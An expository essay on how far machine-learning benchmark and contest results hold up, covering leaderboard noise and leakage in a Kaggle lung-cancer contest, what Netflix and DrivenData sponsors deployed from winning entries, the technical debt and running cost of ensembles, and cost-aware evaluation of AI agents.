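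Rankings also depended on the choice of metric. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two outlines are at their worst point, and a common variant ignores the most extreme 5% of distances. Switching from one to the other moved a team from tenth and last place to first. With the Hausdorff distance, replacing one expert's reference outlines with another's changed the ranking in 6 of 13 comparisons. The third condition is that the metric track what users need. Two metrics that rank the same team first and last cannot both do this well for clinicians, and organisers gave no justification for their metric in 77% of tasks.

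Research papers that announce a new best method have the same weakness. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical-imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of classification papers and 10% of outlining papers attempted a significance test. The typical lead was 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for outlining.

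Suppose a new method gets five more images right than an old one on a test of 500, and the two disagree on 45 images. The new method is then right on 25 of those and the old one on 20. With no prior reason to favour either, the chance that the new method is no better is about 23%. If the same proportions held on 4,000 images, with a split of 200 to 160, that chance would fall below 2%.

Christodoulou and colleagues made a more careful version of this calculation for each paper. Since papers rarely report how often two methods agree, they estimated it from other medical datasets. The chance of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. A paper with a 6% risk of being wrong is still probably right, but the risk exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers. The figures imply that at least about 19% of the leads in classification papers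 are not real, and at least 9% of those in outlining papers. The calculation allows only for chance, so any leakage or repeated use of the test set would add to these percentages. A classification paper would need a test set at least eight times the usual size to support a lead of one point.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages, and found that those with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. Small studies leave more room for lucky scores, but large ones also include a wider range of patients and come closer to ordinary clinical practice, so the trend reflects both differences.

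### The million-dollar lung-cancer contest

In the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a Kaggle contest with $1 million in prizes, entrants had to predict from a chest scan whether a patient would develop lung cancer within a year. Of the 1,972 teams that entered, 394 finished every phase. Entrants had 1,397 scans for training and 198 for the public leaderboard. They received the final test set of 506 scans only after they had submitted their models.

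Each entry gave a probability ŷ of cancer for every patient, and Kaggle scored it by log-loss, where lower is better:

log-loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − ŷᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i developed cancer and 0 otherwise. Forecasting 50% for every patient scores 0.69, and forecasting 26%, the cancer rate in the training data, would score about 0.57 if the rate stayed the same. The winner scored 0.400 on the final set, and the tenth-placed team scored 0.441.

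Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, rebuilt the ten winning systems and compared the contest's public and final scores. Among all teams that finished, the correlation between public and final rank was only 0.23, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the top ten it was 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few teams. Two of the ten winners had scored worse on the public set than they would have by predicting 50% for every patient.

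Adaptive overfitting is only one possible reason for the weak correlation. The public set had only 198 patients, so its scores were noisy. Even the score of the constant 26% forecast would have a standard error of about 0.03 on that set, and first and tenth place on the final set were only 0.04 apart. Entries scored on the same patients share some of that noise, which reduces its effect on their ranking. The final scans were also newer and sharper, with thinner slices, so the comparison includes a distribution shift.

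The public labels had also leaked, because one entrant worked out how to deduce all of them from Kaggle's five-decimal scores. Suppose an entrant forecasts 50% for every patient except one, who gets 90%. If that patient has cancer, the score is 0.69018, and if not, it is 0.70128. An entrant can give several patients different probabilities, chosen so that each combination of labels produces a different score, and recover several labels at once. The entrant shared the method during the contest, and others used it to get perfect public scores. Yu and colleagues warn that very low public scores may therefore come from leaked labels.

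A separate study, *Deep learning for lung cancer detection on screening CT scans*, gives a better idea of how the winning systems perform on other patients. Jacobs, Setio and colleagues (2021) ran the top three systems on 300 scans, half from the contest and half from an independent dataset, and had 11 radiologists assess the same scans. They measured performance by AUC, where higher is better.

| | Place in contest | Final log-loss | AUC on 300 scans |
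|---|---|---|---|
| grt123 | 1 | 0.39975 | 0.877 |
| de Wit and Hammack | 2 | 0.40117 | 0.902 |
| Aidence | 3 | 0.40127 | 0.900 |
| Average radiologist | – | – | 0.917 |

The contest winner had the lowest AUC and was significantly worse than the radiologists. The other two systems did not differ significantly from the radiologists, but this does not show that they are equally good. The three systems' confidence intervals overlap, so the new order is no more certain than the old one, and log-loss and AUC reward somewhat different things. All three systems came fairly close to the radiologists, so the contest had identified capable systems even though it could not establish which was best. Jacobs and colleagues pooled the two halves of their test, so the AUCs do not show how the systems performed on the independent scans alone. They also do not show whether patients would benefit from the systems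 in routine hospital use.

### Why some rankings hold and others do not

The results for ImageNet and for the medical contests look contradictory, but differences in test size explain much of the contrast. When two systems of nearly equal accuracy disagree on a share d of n test cases, their difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(d/n). Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models disagree on about 15% of pictures. At that rate:

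| Number of test cases | Standard error of a lead |
|---|---|
| 20 (median biomedical contest task) | 8.7 points |
| 500 (median classification paper) | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 (minimum suggested by Roelofs and colleagues) | 0.4 points |
| 249,343 (private part of the voting contest) | 0.08 points |

Most biomedical tasks use continuous scores instead of right and wrong answers, so the first row is only a rough guide. Still, a one-point lead is meaningless on 20 cases and well established on 250,000.

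Whether a ranking holds on fresh data depends as much on the gaps between the systems' scores as on the number of test cases. The ImageNet models differed so widely in accuracy that a little noise could not reorder them, but contest finalists are often nearly tied. *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the organisers of 80 biomedical competitions held in 2021, and several reported that entries often performed almost identically, sometimes differing only in the fourth decimal place. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks because near-equal entries can change places by chance even if nobody has overfitted.

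More test cases from the same source do not help if a model relies on accidental patterns in that source. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in a widely used collection of brain scans for identifying the type of tumour, if any. The collection combines several older datasets, and all the scans without tumours came from a different dataset than most of the scans with tumours. A simple program that used only properties of the image file, such as its size and dimensions, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.959. The best neural network, which was given the scan itself, reached 0.989.

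In the same collection, 460 test images, 28.8% of the total, had a near-copy in the training data. When Vangala and colleagues removed these copies, the average score across nine network designs rose by 0.009, although they had expected it to fall. The copies had not inflated the scores, at least under this training schedule. But the cleaned test set still contained the difference between the sources, so the stable scores were not evidence that the networks had learned to recognise tumours.

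When the networks were tested on an outside collection, with every image shared with the first collection removed, average balanced accuracy on the four-class task fell by only three points, but the ranking changed. The network that had ranked first of nine, with 0.950, dropped to seventh, with 0.891, and one that had ranked eighth rose to third. The new ranking is uncertain because there were only 559 outside images, some of them wrongly labelled. Even so, a developer who picked the top network on the original test would have had little reason to expect it to stay on top elsewhere.

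Contest organisers surveyed by Eisenmann and colleagues attributed 23% of failure cases to problems with generalisation, and models also failed to generalise in one contest designed to imitate deployment. The organisers judged that 43% of the winning systems beat the previous state of the art, but that only 11% of the competitions had solved the underlying problem. These are opinions from people with a stake in their own contests, but they suggest that a winning system can represent progress without being ready for use in a new hospital.

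### How far competitions guard against leakage

Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work for Kaggle, argue that competitions should be the gold standard for evaluating generative AI. They think overfitting is now less of a danger than leakage, where a model can use information about the answers that it shouldn't have. They propose treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone posts it online or sends it to a model on someone else's server. Under that rule, a fixed public benchmark counts as leaked almost immediately. In a competition, hundreds or thousands of teams attempt a new task at once, and the platform can run their models on hidden data without network access.

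Sculley and colleagues' own examples show that competitions leak too. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real recordings but stored the numbers at a lower precision, which left a tiny statistical trace in every positive case. In an earthquake contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and included a graph of it. Sculley and colleagues write that a competition has more ways to go wrong than right. The advantage, they claim, is that so many people searching for an edge will quickly expose a leak. The lung-cancer contest supports this claim, since an entrant published the trick for reading the public labels. A final test set released after the deadline made those labels useless for winning.

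The best protection is to score models on data that did not exist when their developers built them. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest in which 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined. For a mathematics contest, an international team wrote new problems. The Konwinski Prize tests AI systems on a version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench designed to avoid contamination. It freezes each submission for three months, then scores it on fixing real software faults that people reported in the meantime.

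Organisers can also build a distribution shift into the test. The contest described in *Ribonanza* asked for models that predict chemical measurements related to the structure of RNA molecules. The training and public test molecules were 115 to 206 units long, while the private test molecules were 207 to 457 units long, and laboratories made and measured most of the private test molecules after the contest had begun. A high score on the private test is evidence for the first condition and for one part of the second. Sculley and colleagues report that entrants in an earlier contest, on how quickly RNA vaccines degrade, improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks. The hosts confirmed that the solutions also worked on molecules much longer than those in the contest data.

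The evidence for using old competitions as a continuing test is weaker. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they examined contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets. Past contests are therefore no longer fresh data for those models or for AI agents built on them. The reassuring results of Roelofs and colleagues also come from contests that ended by 2019, in which people decided what to try next. An agent that tests hundreds of candidates and learns from each score is closer to the automated searches of Schröder and colleagues, in which the candidates became more overfitted as the search went on.

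Sculley and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from the re-tests than the data support. They describe public leaderboards as a remarkably good guide to the order of entries on private data, but Roelofs and colleagues had left rank changes out of their analysis, and the top rankings in the medical contests were often unstable. A well-run competition with a large, new test set gives good evidence that a gain is real, better than a benchmark whose answers are public. It does not establish that the metric matches users' needs or that the system is worth its cost. Sculley and colleagues list the connection between competition results and real-world performance as a subject for future study.

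## What sponsors did with winning entries

It is easiest to tell whether a contest result was put to use when the sponsor has published what it did afterwards. Netflix did so in unusual detail after its million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings. The company used more of the work than the usual account suggests, though writers often cite the prize as proof that winning entries go to waste.

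### The contest Netflix set

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its recommendation program, Cinematch, suggested films based on the one-to-five-star ratings customers had given other films. According to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), Netflix turned to outsiders because its small team would have needed a long time to test each of the many published alternatives to Cinematch on the company's roughly one billion ratings. Researchers had tried them on only a few million. That October, Netflix offered $1 million for predictions 10% more accurate than Cinematch's.

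*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes how the contest worked. Entrants received 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and had to predict 2.8 million more, chosen from the most recent. Netflix randomly split these 2.8 million into a public quiz set and a private test set. Each team could get at most one score a day.

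The metric was root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²]

r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵢ is the rating the customer gave, and n is the number of ratings. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. If three predictions are wrong by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars, the average error is 1 star but the RMSE is 1.22.

Predicting that every user would give a film its average rating produced an RMSE of 1.054 on the quiz set. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. To win, a team had to lower Cinematch's test-set RMSE by 10%, to 0.8572, which meant cutting the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

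The version of Cinematch that set this baseline was weaker than the one Netflix ran. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, the working system also used other data that substantially improved its RMSE, and Netflix left those data out when it computed the contest baseline. The entries might have gained from the same data, so a 10% lead in the contest did not show how much better an entry would be than the system customers already had.

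### Two models out of 107

After a year, three researchers at AT&T Labs, competing as BellKor, had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% and won a $50,000 Progress Prize. Their entry blended 107 sets of predictions. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), a paper written at Netflix, reports that the team had put in more than 2,000 hours. BellKor handed over its source code, and Netflix's engineers looked for the parts that contributed most and picked two, matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine.

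Matrix factorisation starts from a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. Nearly 99% of the cells are empty, because most customers have rated only a few films. The method gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, perhaps 20 to 40, and adjusts them until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. To predict a missing rating, it multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds the results. Suppose the customer's numbers are (1.0, −0.5) and the film's are (0.8, 0.4). The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so if the average rating is 3.6 stars, the prediction is 4.2. Some of the numbers may measure something recognisable, such as comedy against drama, and others may have no obvious meaning.

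A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network with two layers. One layer holds a customer's ratings, with a unit for each film the customer has rated. The other has hidden units, each either on or off, which come to represent patterns of taste during training. "Restricted" means that connections run only between the layers. The network uses the known ratings to calculate how likely each hidden unit is to be on, then uses those probabilities to calculate the probability of each star rating for a new film. If it gives three stars a probability of 10%, four stars 50% and five stars 40%, the predicted rating is the weighted average, 4.3.

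Amatriain gives the errors of the two models and their blend. The other rows come from the contest's published results. The percentages are relative to Cinematch's error on the quiz set.

| Predictor | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Blend of those two | 0.88 | 7.5% |
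| BellKor's 107 sets of predictions, 2007 | 0.8712 | 8.4% |
| Winning ensemble, 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

The blend's improvement is (0.9514 − 0.88) / 0.9514, or about 7.5%. Amatriain rounds its error to two decimal places, so the exact figure is between about 7% and 8%. Two models achieved about three quarters of the 10% target, and the rest of BellKor's 2007 entry added only about another percentage point. Bell and colleagues also found that most of their improvement came from relatively few methods. They added variants of these because a contest rewards small increments.

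Netflix could not simply install the two models. BellKor had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix by then had more than 5 billion, and the models could not adapt as customers added new ratings. Amatriain writes that the engineers overcame both problems and put the models into production, where they were still running in 2013. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) confirmed in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

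### Why Netflix left the winning ensemble out

The contest continued until July 2009. By then BellKor had merged with two other teams, Pragmatic Theory and BigChaos (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009, *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*). Their joint entry, a blend of hundreds of models, scored 0.8567 on the test set, 10.06% better than Cinematch. A rival group matched that score. To six decimal places the errors were 0.856704 and 0.856714, but only four counted under the rules, so the $1 million went to the entry that had arrived 20 minutes earlier.

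The gain was real by the first of the four conditions. The winning entry improved on Cinematch by 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the test set, so almost three years of daily feedback had inflated the improvement by about 0.03 percentage points. The winners' error was 0.0013 higher on the test set than on the quiz set, but Cinematch's error was also 0.0011 higher, so nearly all of the gap came from slightly harder ratings in the test set rather than from overfitting to the leaderboard.

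Netflix never put this 2009 ensemble into service. In the well-known version of the story, as told by the statistics blog FlowingData (2012), a team won the million dollars and Netflix "never integrated the algorithm into production". That version leaves out the two models from 2007.

Amatriain gives two reasons for the decision. Netflix tested some of the ensemble's new methods on stored data and judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Amatriain publishes neither the measured gain nor the estimated work, so outsiders cannot check that judgement, but the contest scores make it plausible. Moving from the two-model blend to the full ensemble would have cut the error by about 0.025 stars, from 0.88 to 0.855. There was also little accuracy left to gain, because people's ratings vary for no consistent reason, which limits how well any system can predict them. Amatriain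 and Feuerverger et al. both think the 10% target was close to that limit.

Netflix had also moved on from predicting ratings. When it mailed DVDs, a star rating was its main sign that a customer had watched a film. Streaming let it record what customers played, when and on which device, and which suggestions they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that Netflix used these data to find much better ways to help people choose something to watch than picking titles with high predicted ratings.

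RMSE fits that purpose poorly because it doesn't measure whether films are in the right order. Suppose a customer would rate film X four stars and film Y three. System S predicts 4.4 and 3.9, while system T predicts 3.4 and 3.5. T has the lower RMSE, 0.55 against 0.70, but it ranks Y above X. RMSE also counts an error on an obscure title as heavily as one on a title at the top of the screen. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, a typical customer loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, although the home page may hold about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each.

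The predicted rating survived as one ingredient among several. Amatriain describes a simple ranking formula:

score(u, v) = w₁ p(v) + w₂ r(u, v) + b

Here p(v) is the popularity of video v, r(u, v) is the rating that the system predicts user u would give it, and b is a constant. A learning algorithm sets the weights w₁ and w₂ from historical data. Popularity is a strong predictor of what people will watch, but ranking by popularity alone gives everyone the same list. The predicted rating personalizes it. Netflix later added many other inputs, some of which had no effect and some of which greatly improved the ranking.

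In 2017 Netflix replaced the star ratings on its streaming service with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down (Netflix, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*). *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that thumbs had drawn 200% more ratings than stars in a test with hundreds of thousands of users. Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice-president, saw a large mismatch between how people rated titles and what they watched (Tubefilter, *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up*, 2017). Stars remained only on the DVD service, which was down to 4 million subscribers (Associated Press, *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, 2017).

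Little of this was apparent when Netflix awarded the prize. Netflix was licensing the solution from the winners, who owned it. *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Copeland, 2009) reported from the ceremony that chief executive Reed Hastings expected the winning approach to make recommendations twice as good. A sponsor's statement on the day of an award is therefore poor evidence of what it will use. Hastings also announced another $1 million contest, on using what customers had watched to recommend films to those who rate nothing. It would have been closer to the problem Netflix later worked on, but the company cancelled it after researchers argued that customers might be identifiable from the supposedly anonymous data.

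As a way to obtain working software, the contest did fairly well in its first year and added little after that. Netflix took its two models from the work that won the $50,000 prize, and most of the later effort went into accuracy gains that it did not use. The $50,000 prize alone might not have drawn the same teams, though. Netflix's papers establish that it used the two models, but it has not published how much they improved customers' viewing.

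The contest also spread ideas beyond Netflix. The rules required Progress Prize winners to describe their methods, and Netflix published BellKor's paper with the announcement reproduced in KDnuggets' *Netflix 2007 Progress Prize goes to team KorBell (aka BellKor)* (2007). An entrant using the name Simon Funk had already explained on his blog how to run matrix factorisation on very large tables by improving the numbers a little at a time. In a sidebar to Bell and colleagues' article, Tom Conrad, technology chief of the internet radio service Pandora, says his company built some of the contest's ideas into its own system.

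### Entries that went into service

Other sponsors used more of their winning entries. DrivenData runs contests for public agencies, charities and research groups. *Life beyond the leaderboard*, a review by its co-founder Greg Lipstein, names 14 of these contests and describes six whose winning models went into use in some form.

In the MagNet contest, entrants forecast disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, which can disrupt satellite navigation and power grids. A combination of the top solutions had 30% less error on unseen data than the benchmark model of the US National Centers for Environmental Information. Researchers at the centres and their parent agency, NOAA, then worked with one of the winners to build an ensemble of only the top two models. It now feeds NOAA's real-time geomagnetic model, whose predictions are public.

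In another contest, entrants built software to recognise individual beluga whales in overhead photographs, so that two US agencies could monitor endangered populations. The winners adapted methods for recognising human faces. Wild Me, a conservation group, added the winning solution to Flukebook, its online platform for identifying marine animals, and extended the approach to dolphins and lions. This is modest evidence that the method works under distribution shift, although Lipstein gives no accuracy figures for the new species.

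In NASA's Pose Bowl contest, entrants wrote code to detect a spacecraft in images taken by a small inspector craft, which might one day assess damaged ships in orbit. The organisers ran the code on computing resources that imitated the limits of real spacecraft hardware, so a detector too slow or too large for the job would have failed during the contest instead of afterwards. NASA later installed the second-place entry on a CubeSat, a miniature satellite, where it runs in real time. Lipstein does not explain why NASA preferred it to the winner, but the choice is less surprising because contests can seldom separate the top few places.

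DrivenData did some of the adapting itself. In a contest on footage from cameras left in the wild to record animals, the best model identified species with more than 95% accuracy. DrivenData's engineers worked with the winner and with wildlife researchers to simplify the model, then released it as Zamba, available as a software package and as a web application for people who don't program. Zamba has more than 350 users and has processed over a million images and videos. After a contest on detecting harmful algae in lakes from satellite pictures, DrivenData worked with NASA and state health agencies to streamline the winning algorithms into a tool called CyFi. In the sixth case, a contest on the wind speed of tropical storms, a NASA team put the winning model on its public hurricane website.

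In several of the remaining contests, sponsors used something other than an entry. A contest on counting and identifying the catch of fishing boats led companies and a conservation charity to invest more in computer vision. Another produced labelled drone images of African cities, which a later project combined with other data to train a new model for mapping buildings. The World Bank hired the fifth-placed entrant in its contest on predicting poverty. The Learning Agency says the dataset from a contest on marking school essays helped launch automated essay scoring. These outcomes may be valuable, but they don't show that a high place on the leaderboard led to a better deployed system.

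Lipstein's review is limited as evidence because DrivenData makes its money from contests, chose the examples, and did not give the total number of contests it had run. Lipstein acknowledges that sometimes "nothing else happens" after a contest, but does not say how often. Six deployments would be a rate of 10% if the company had run 60 contests, but 5% if it had run 120. Lipstein also counts users and images and compares error rates, but does not say whether the condition of whale populations, power grids or lake water has improved.

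### What sponsors can learn from a score

Tauchert, Buxmann and Lambinus (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Data Science*, interviewed ten data scientists about how organisations use Kaggle. The interviewees valued discussing a problem with entrants and learning new methods, but said that a contest can cover only a fraction of the tasks in a typical data science project. The researchers derived 12 factors, in three categories, that influence how successful an organisation considers its contest. An organisation can consider a contest successful without running any of the entries.

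*The Challenges of Knowledge Combination in ML-based Crowdsourcing* (Bumann and Teigland, 2021) describes a Swedish case in which a consortium wanted to predict the spread of an invasive shrimp in the Baltic Sea. The consortium had earlier considered making a dashboard of marine data, which one member thought would help a government agency. It dropped the idea when a data scientist pointed out that a dashboard might not need machine learning, and looked for something more advanced. It chose a problem that suited the technology over a tool that had a likely user.

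Much of the important work was done before the contest began. Invasive species often travel in ships' ballast water, but the consortium could not find good data on shipping routes, so it used a list of relevant ports, which its members admitted might be unrealistic. Entrants had no part in that decision, and a model could fit the dataset they received perfectly and still rest on a poor assumption about how the shrimp spreads. One entrant asked how anyone in that position could know whether a model would be useful. Another estimated that 80% of the work in data science is preparing data, which Kaggle contests do not teach.

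The contest ran for three months in 2020 with a prize of €150, and 30 people made 221 submissions. Early on, entrants found a flaw in the data that made a perfect score easy to get. When someone exploited it, a consortium member with no background in data science saw the score of 1.00000 and suggested inviting the new leader to share their insights. Other entrants objected that worthless models might win the prize. The consortium then required everyone to submit code and had its judges consider the method as well as the score. Even without the flaw, its data scientists had to read the entries to judge which would be useful in practice. The study's observations end in June 2020, too early to show whether anyone deployed an entry.

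### Features the used entries share

The table compares Netflix with the six DrivenData cases.

| Contest | What went into service | Who adapted or installed it | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Two models from the 2007 entry, rebuilt | Netflix's engineers | Netflix's customers |
| MagNet | Ensemble of the top two models | NOAA researchers and a winner | People who rely on NOAA's forecasts |
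| Belugas | Winning solution | Wild Me | Two US agencies |
| Pose Bowl | Second-placed entry | NASA | NASA |
| Camera footage (Zamba) | Simplified winning model | DrivenData, a winner and researchers | Wildlife researchers |
| Lake algae (CyFi) | Streamlined winning algorithms | DrivenData and NASA | Water managers and health agencies |
| Tropical storms | Winning model | NASA | Visitors to NASA's hurricane website |

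In every case, an organisation had a use for the result and staff to do the work after the contest, which usually included changing the code. In MagNet and Zamba, a winner helped adapt the code, which presumably saved others from working out unfamiliar research code. These features relate mainly to the third and fourth conditions. A sponsor that knows its users can notice when the metric does not match what they need, and simplifying a model cuts the cost of running it.

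However, Netflix also had users in mind, real data and capable engineers, and it still did not deploy the winning ensemble. One difference was in the contest rules. Netflix's entrants uploaded only a list of predicted ratings, so a model could be as large and slow as its builders liked. Pose Bowl's entrants had to submit code that ran under limits similar to those in flight. Lipstein recommends such realistic constraints where they are relevant, but describes them in detail only for Pose Bowl, so they cannot explain the other successes. The Netflix Prize also lasted almost three years while the company's business was changing, and a metric that suited DVDs had lost much of its value by the time anyone won.

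Seven cases are too few to establish what makes a sponsor use an entry, and a bigger problem is that six of them are successes selected by a contest host. Few organisations pay for a contest without a purpose, so the unused entries from the host's other contests may have had intended users too. If nearly all sponsors start with an intended user, having one does not explain why some entries were used and others were not. The causation may also be reversed, since a sponsor that sees a 30% reduction in error has good reason to pay for engineers. A host such as DrivenData could settle much of this by publishing the outcome of every contest it has run, including those whose entries went unused.

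## What it costs to run a winning method

The last of the four conditions is that the benefit must exceed the cost, and Netflix's engineers judged that the winning ensemble did not meet it. Leaderboard scores don't help engineers make this judgement, because an entry gets the same score whether it runs on a phone or needs a rack of servers.

### Hidden technical debt

The best-known account of these burdens is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by ten engineers at Google. Technical debt, a term from software engineering, is the later work that a team takes on when it builds something in a hurry. The debt can be worth taking on, but it slows progress and causes more faults until someone tidies the code. Machine learning systems carry the usual debt plus some of their own, because their behaviour depends on data as well as code.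 Sculley later co-wrote the paper that calls competitions the gold standard, so the critique does not come from an opponent of contests.

Sculley and colleagues estimate that machine learning code may make up at most 5% of a mature system. Most of the rest moves data into and out of the model. The parts also depend on each other, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input changes, retraining can shift the weight that the model puts on every other input. Correcting an input can also make predictions worse. For example, a crop-disease model might learn to allow for a weather feed that reads two degrees too high. If the weather team then fixes the feed without telling anyone, the model will still adjust for an error that is no longer there.

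An ensemble can also get worse when one of its members improves. Suppose three classifiers vote on 100 photographs and each gets a different ten wrong. The two correct votes outweigh each mistake, so the ensemble gets all 100 right. An engineer then replaces the third classifier with one that gets only six wrong, but the first classifier gets the same six wrong. The ensemble now fails on those six, and its accuracy drops to 94%.

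Every added model needs data feeds, monitoring and retraining. Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model predicts each label with how often that label actually occurs, capping the actions a system can take automatically, and monitoring the suppliers of its data. Retraining also creates work because a cut-off set by hand for the old model may be wrong for the new one.

The engineers wrote from experience and measured none of these costs. They concede that technical debt has no strict metric, but still conclude that it is rarely wise to accept a "massive" increase in complexity for a tiny gain in accuracy. Whether that holds depends on how many people use the system and how much a right answer is worth to them.

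### The price of half a percentage point

Imagine that a team offers the owner of the leaf-disease app an ensemble of ten networks that raises accuracy by half a percentage point, with these assumptions:

- Growers send 10 million photographs a year.
- One network costs 0.1 cents per photograph to run, and ten cost 1 cent.
- Each of the nine extra networks takes a tenth of an engineer's year for data feeds, monitoring and retraining. At $200,000 per engineer-year, that comes to $180,000 a year.
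- Installing the ensemble costs $90,000, which the company spreads over three years at $30,000 a year.

The extra computing costs $90,000 a year, which brings the total to $300,000. In return, the app gets 50,000 more photographs right. The ensemble therefore pays only if each additional right answer is worth more than $6. In general:

break-even value = c/g + F/(n × g)

Here c is the extra computing cost per request, g is the gain in accuracy, F is the extra yearly cost of installation and upkeep, and n is the number of requests a year. For the leaf app, computing contributes $1.80 and engineers' work $4.20. If F stays the same, the result depends heavily on traffic:

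| Photographs a year | Additional right answers | Extra computing | Installation and upkeep | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | $900 | $210,000 | $421.80 |
| 10 million | 50,000 | $90,000 | $210,000 | $6.00 |
| 1 billion | 5 million | $9 million | $210,000 | $1.84 |

A gain can therefore be worth paying for at a search engine but not at a small firm. The break-even value of $6 also depends on the whole half-point gain being real. If half of the gain is a selection effect, the break-even value doubles to $12.

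A company that looks only at the average cost across all ten networks can miss a better choice. The best two networks might deliver 0.3 of the 0.5 points and cost $40,000 a year more than one, or $1.33 for each of their 30,000 additional right answers. The other eight would then add 20,000 right answers for $260,000, or $13 each. If a right answer is worth $8, the full ensemble is worth its average cost of $6 per additional right answer, but the company would do better to install only two networks.

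Delay is harder to estimate. If one network takes 50 milliseconds, ten in a row take half a second. Ten machines can run them side by side, but the reply isn't ready until the slowest one finishes. If each network is slow on 1% of requests, independently of the others, at least one of the ten is slow on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of requests.

Engineers can sometimes avoid these costs through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. The software that runs a model also affects its speed and accuracy. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of one image-recognition network on one small computer with five software frameworks. The delay ranged from 2.3 to 285 milliseconds, and accuracy differed by up to 4.6 points, about nine times the gain in the leaf example.

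### Agents that buy accuracy with computing

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal in several steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Agents can call a model many times per task, so two agents with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-tested three prominent agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. The agents run the code that the model writes and, when it fails, debug it, explore alternatives or have the model reflect on what went wrong. One of the simpler methods, warming, asks the model again up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. Another, escalation, starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only if the code fails its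 example tests.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents, but Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. Escalation beat a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5 at less than half the cost. None of the papers that introduced the agents reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of none that compared its agent with these simple methods.

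Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a system that can check answers becomes more accurate just by trying more times. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. They conclude that even researchers who don't care about money should control for cost, because otherwise they can't tell whether a gain came from a better idea or from more attempts.

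The result comes from HumanEval's short problems, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder ones. The simple methods also depend on tests that show when an answer is wrong. The leaf app has no such test, so asking its model again would not reveal which diagnosis to trust.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting agents' accuracy against their cost to find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. They also show that developers can optimize for both directly. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, they searched for prompts that were both effective and short. This cut the running cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

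Some later benchmarks have adopted this approach. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) logs the cost of each task and places models on a cost–accuracy curve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents that attack or defend computer systems, stops each run when it reaches a spending limit. Because the agents don't know the limit, it shouldn't affect how they work, so one set of runs can show how many tasks an agent would have solved at any smaller budget. The benchmark also reports cost per solved question. According to *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), cost is also recorded in the public run files of tau-bench, a test of agents that use tools while dealing with a customer. The paper warns that an overall success rate can hide poor reliability as well as high cost.

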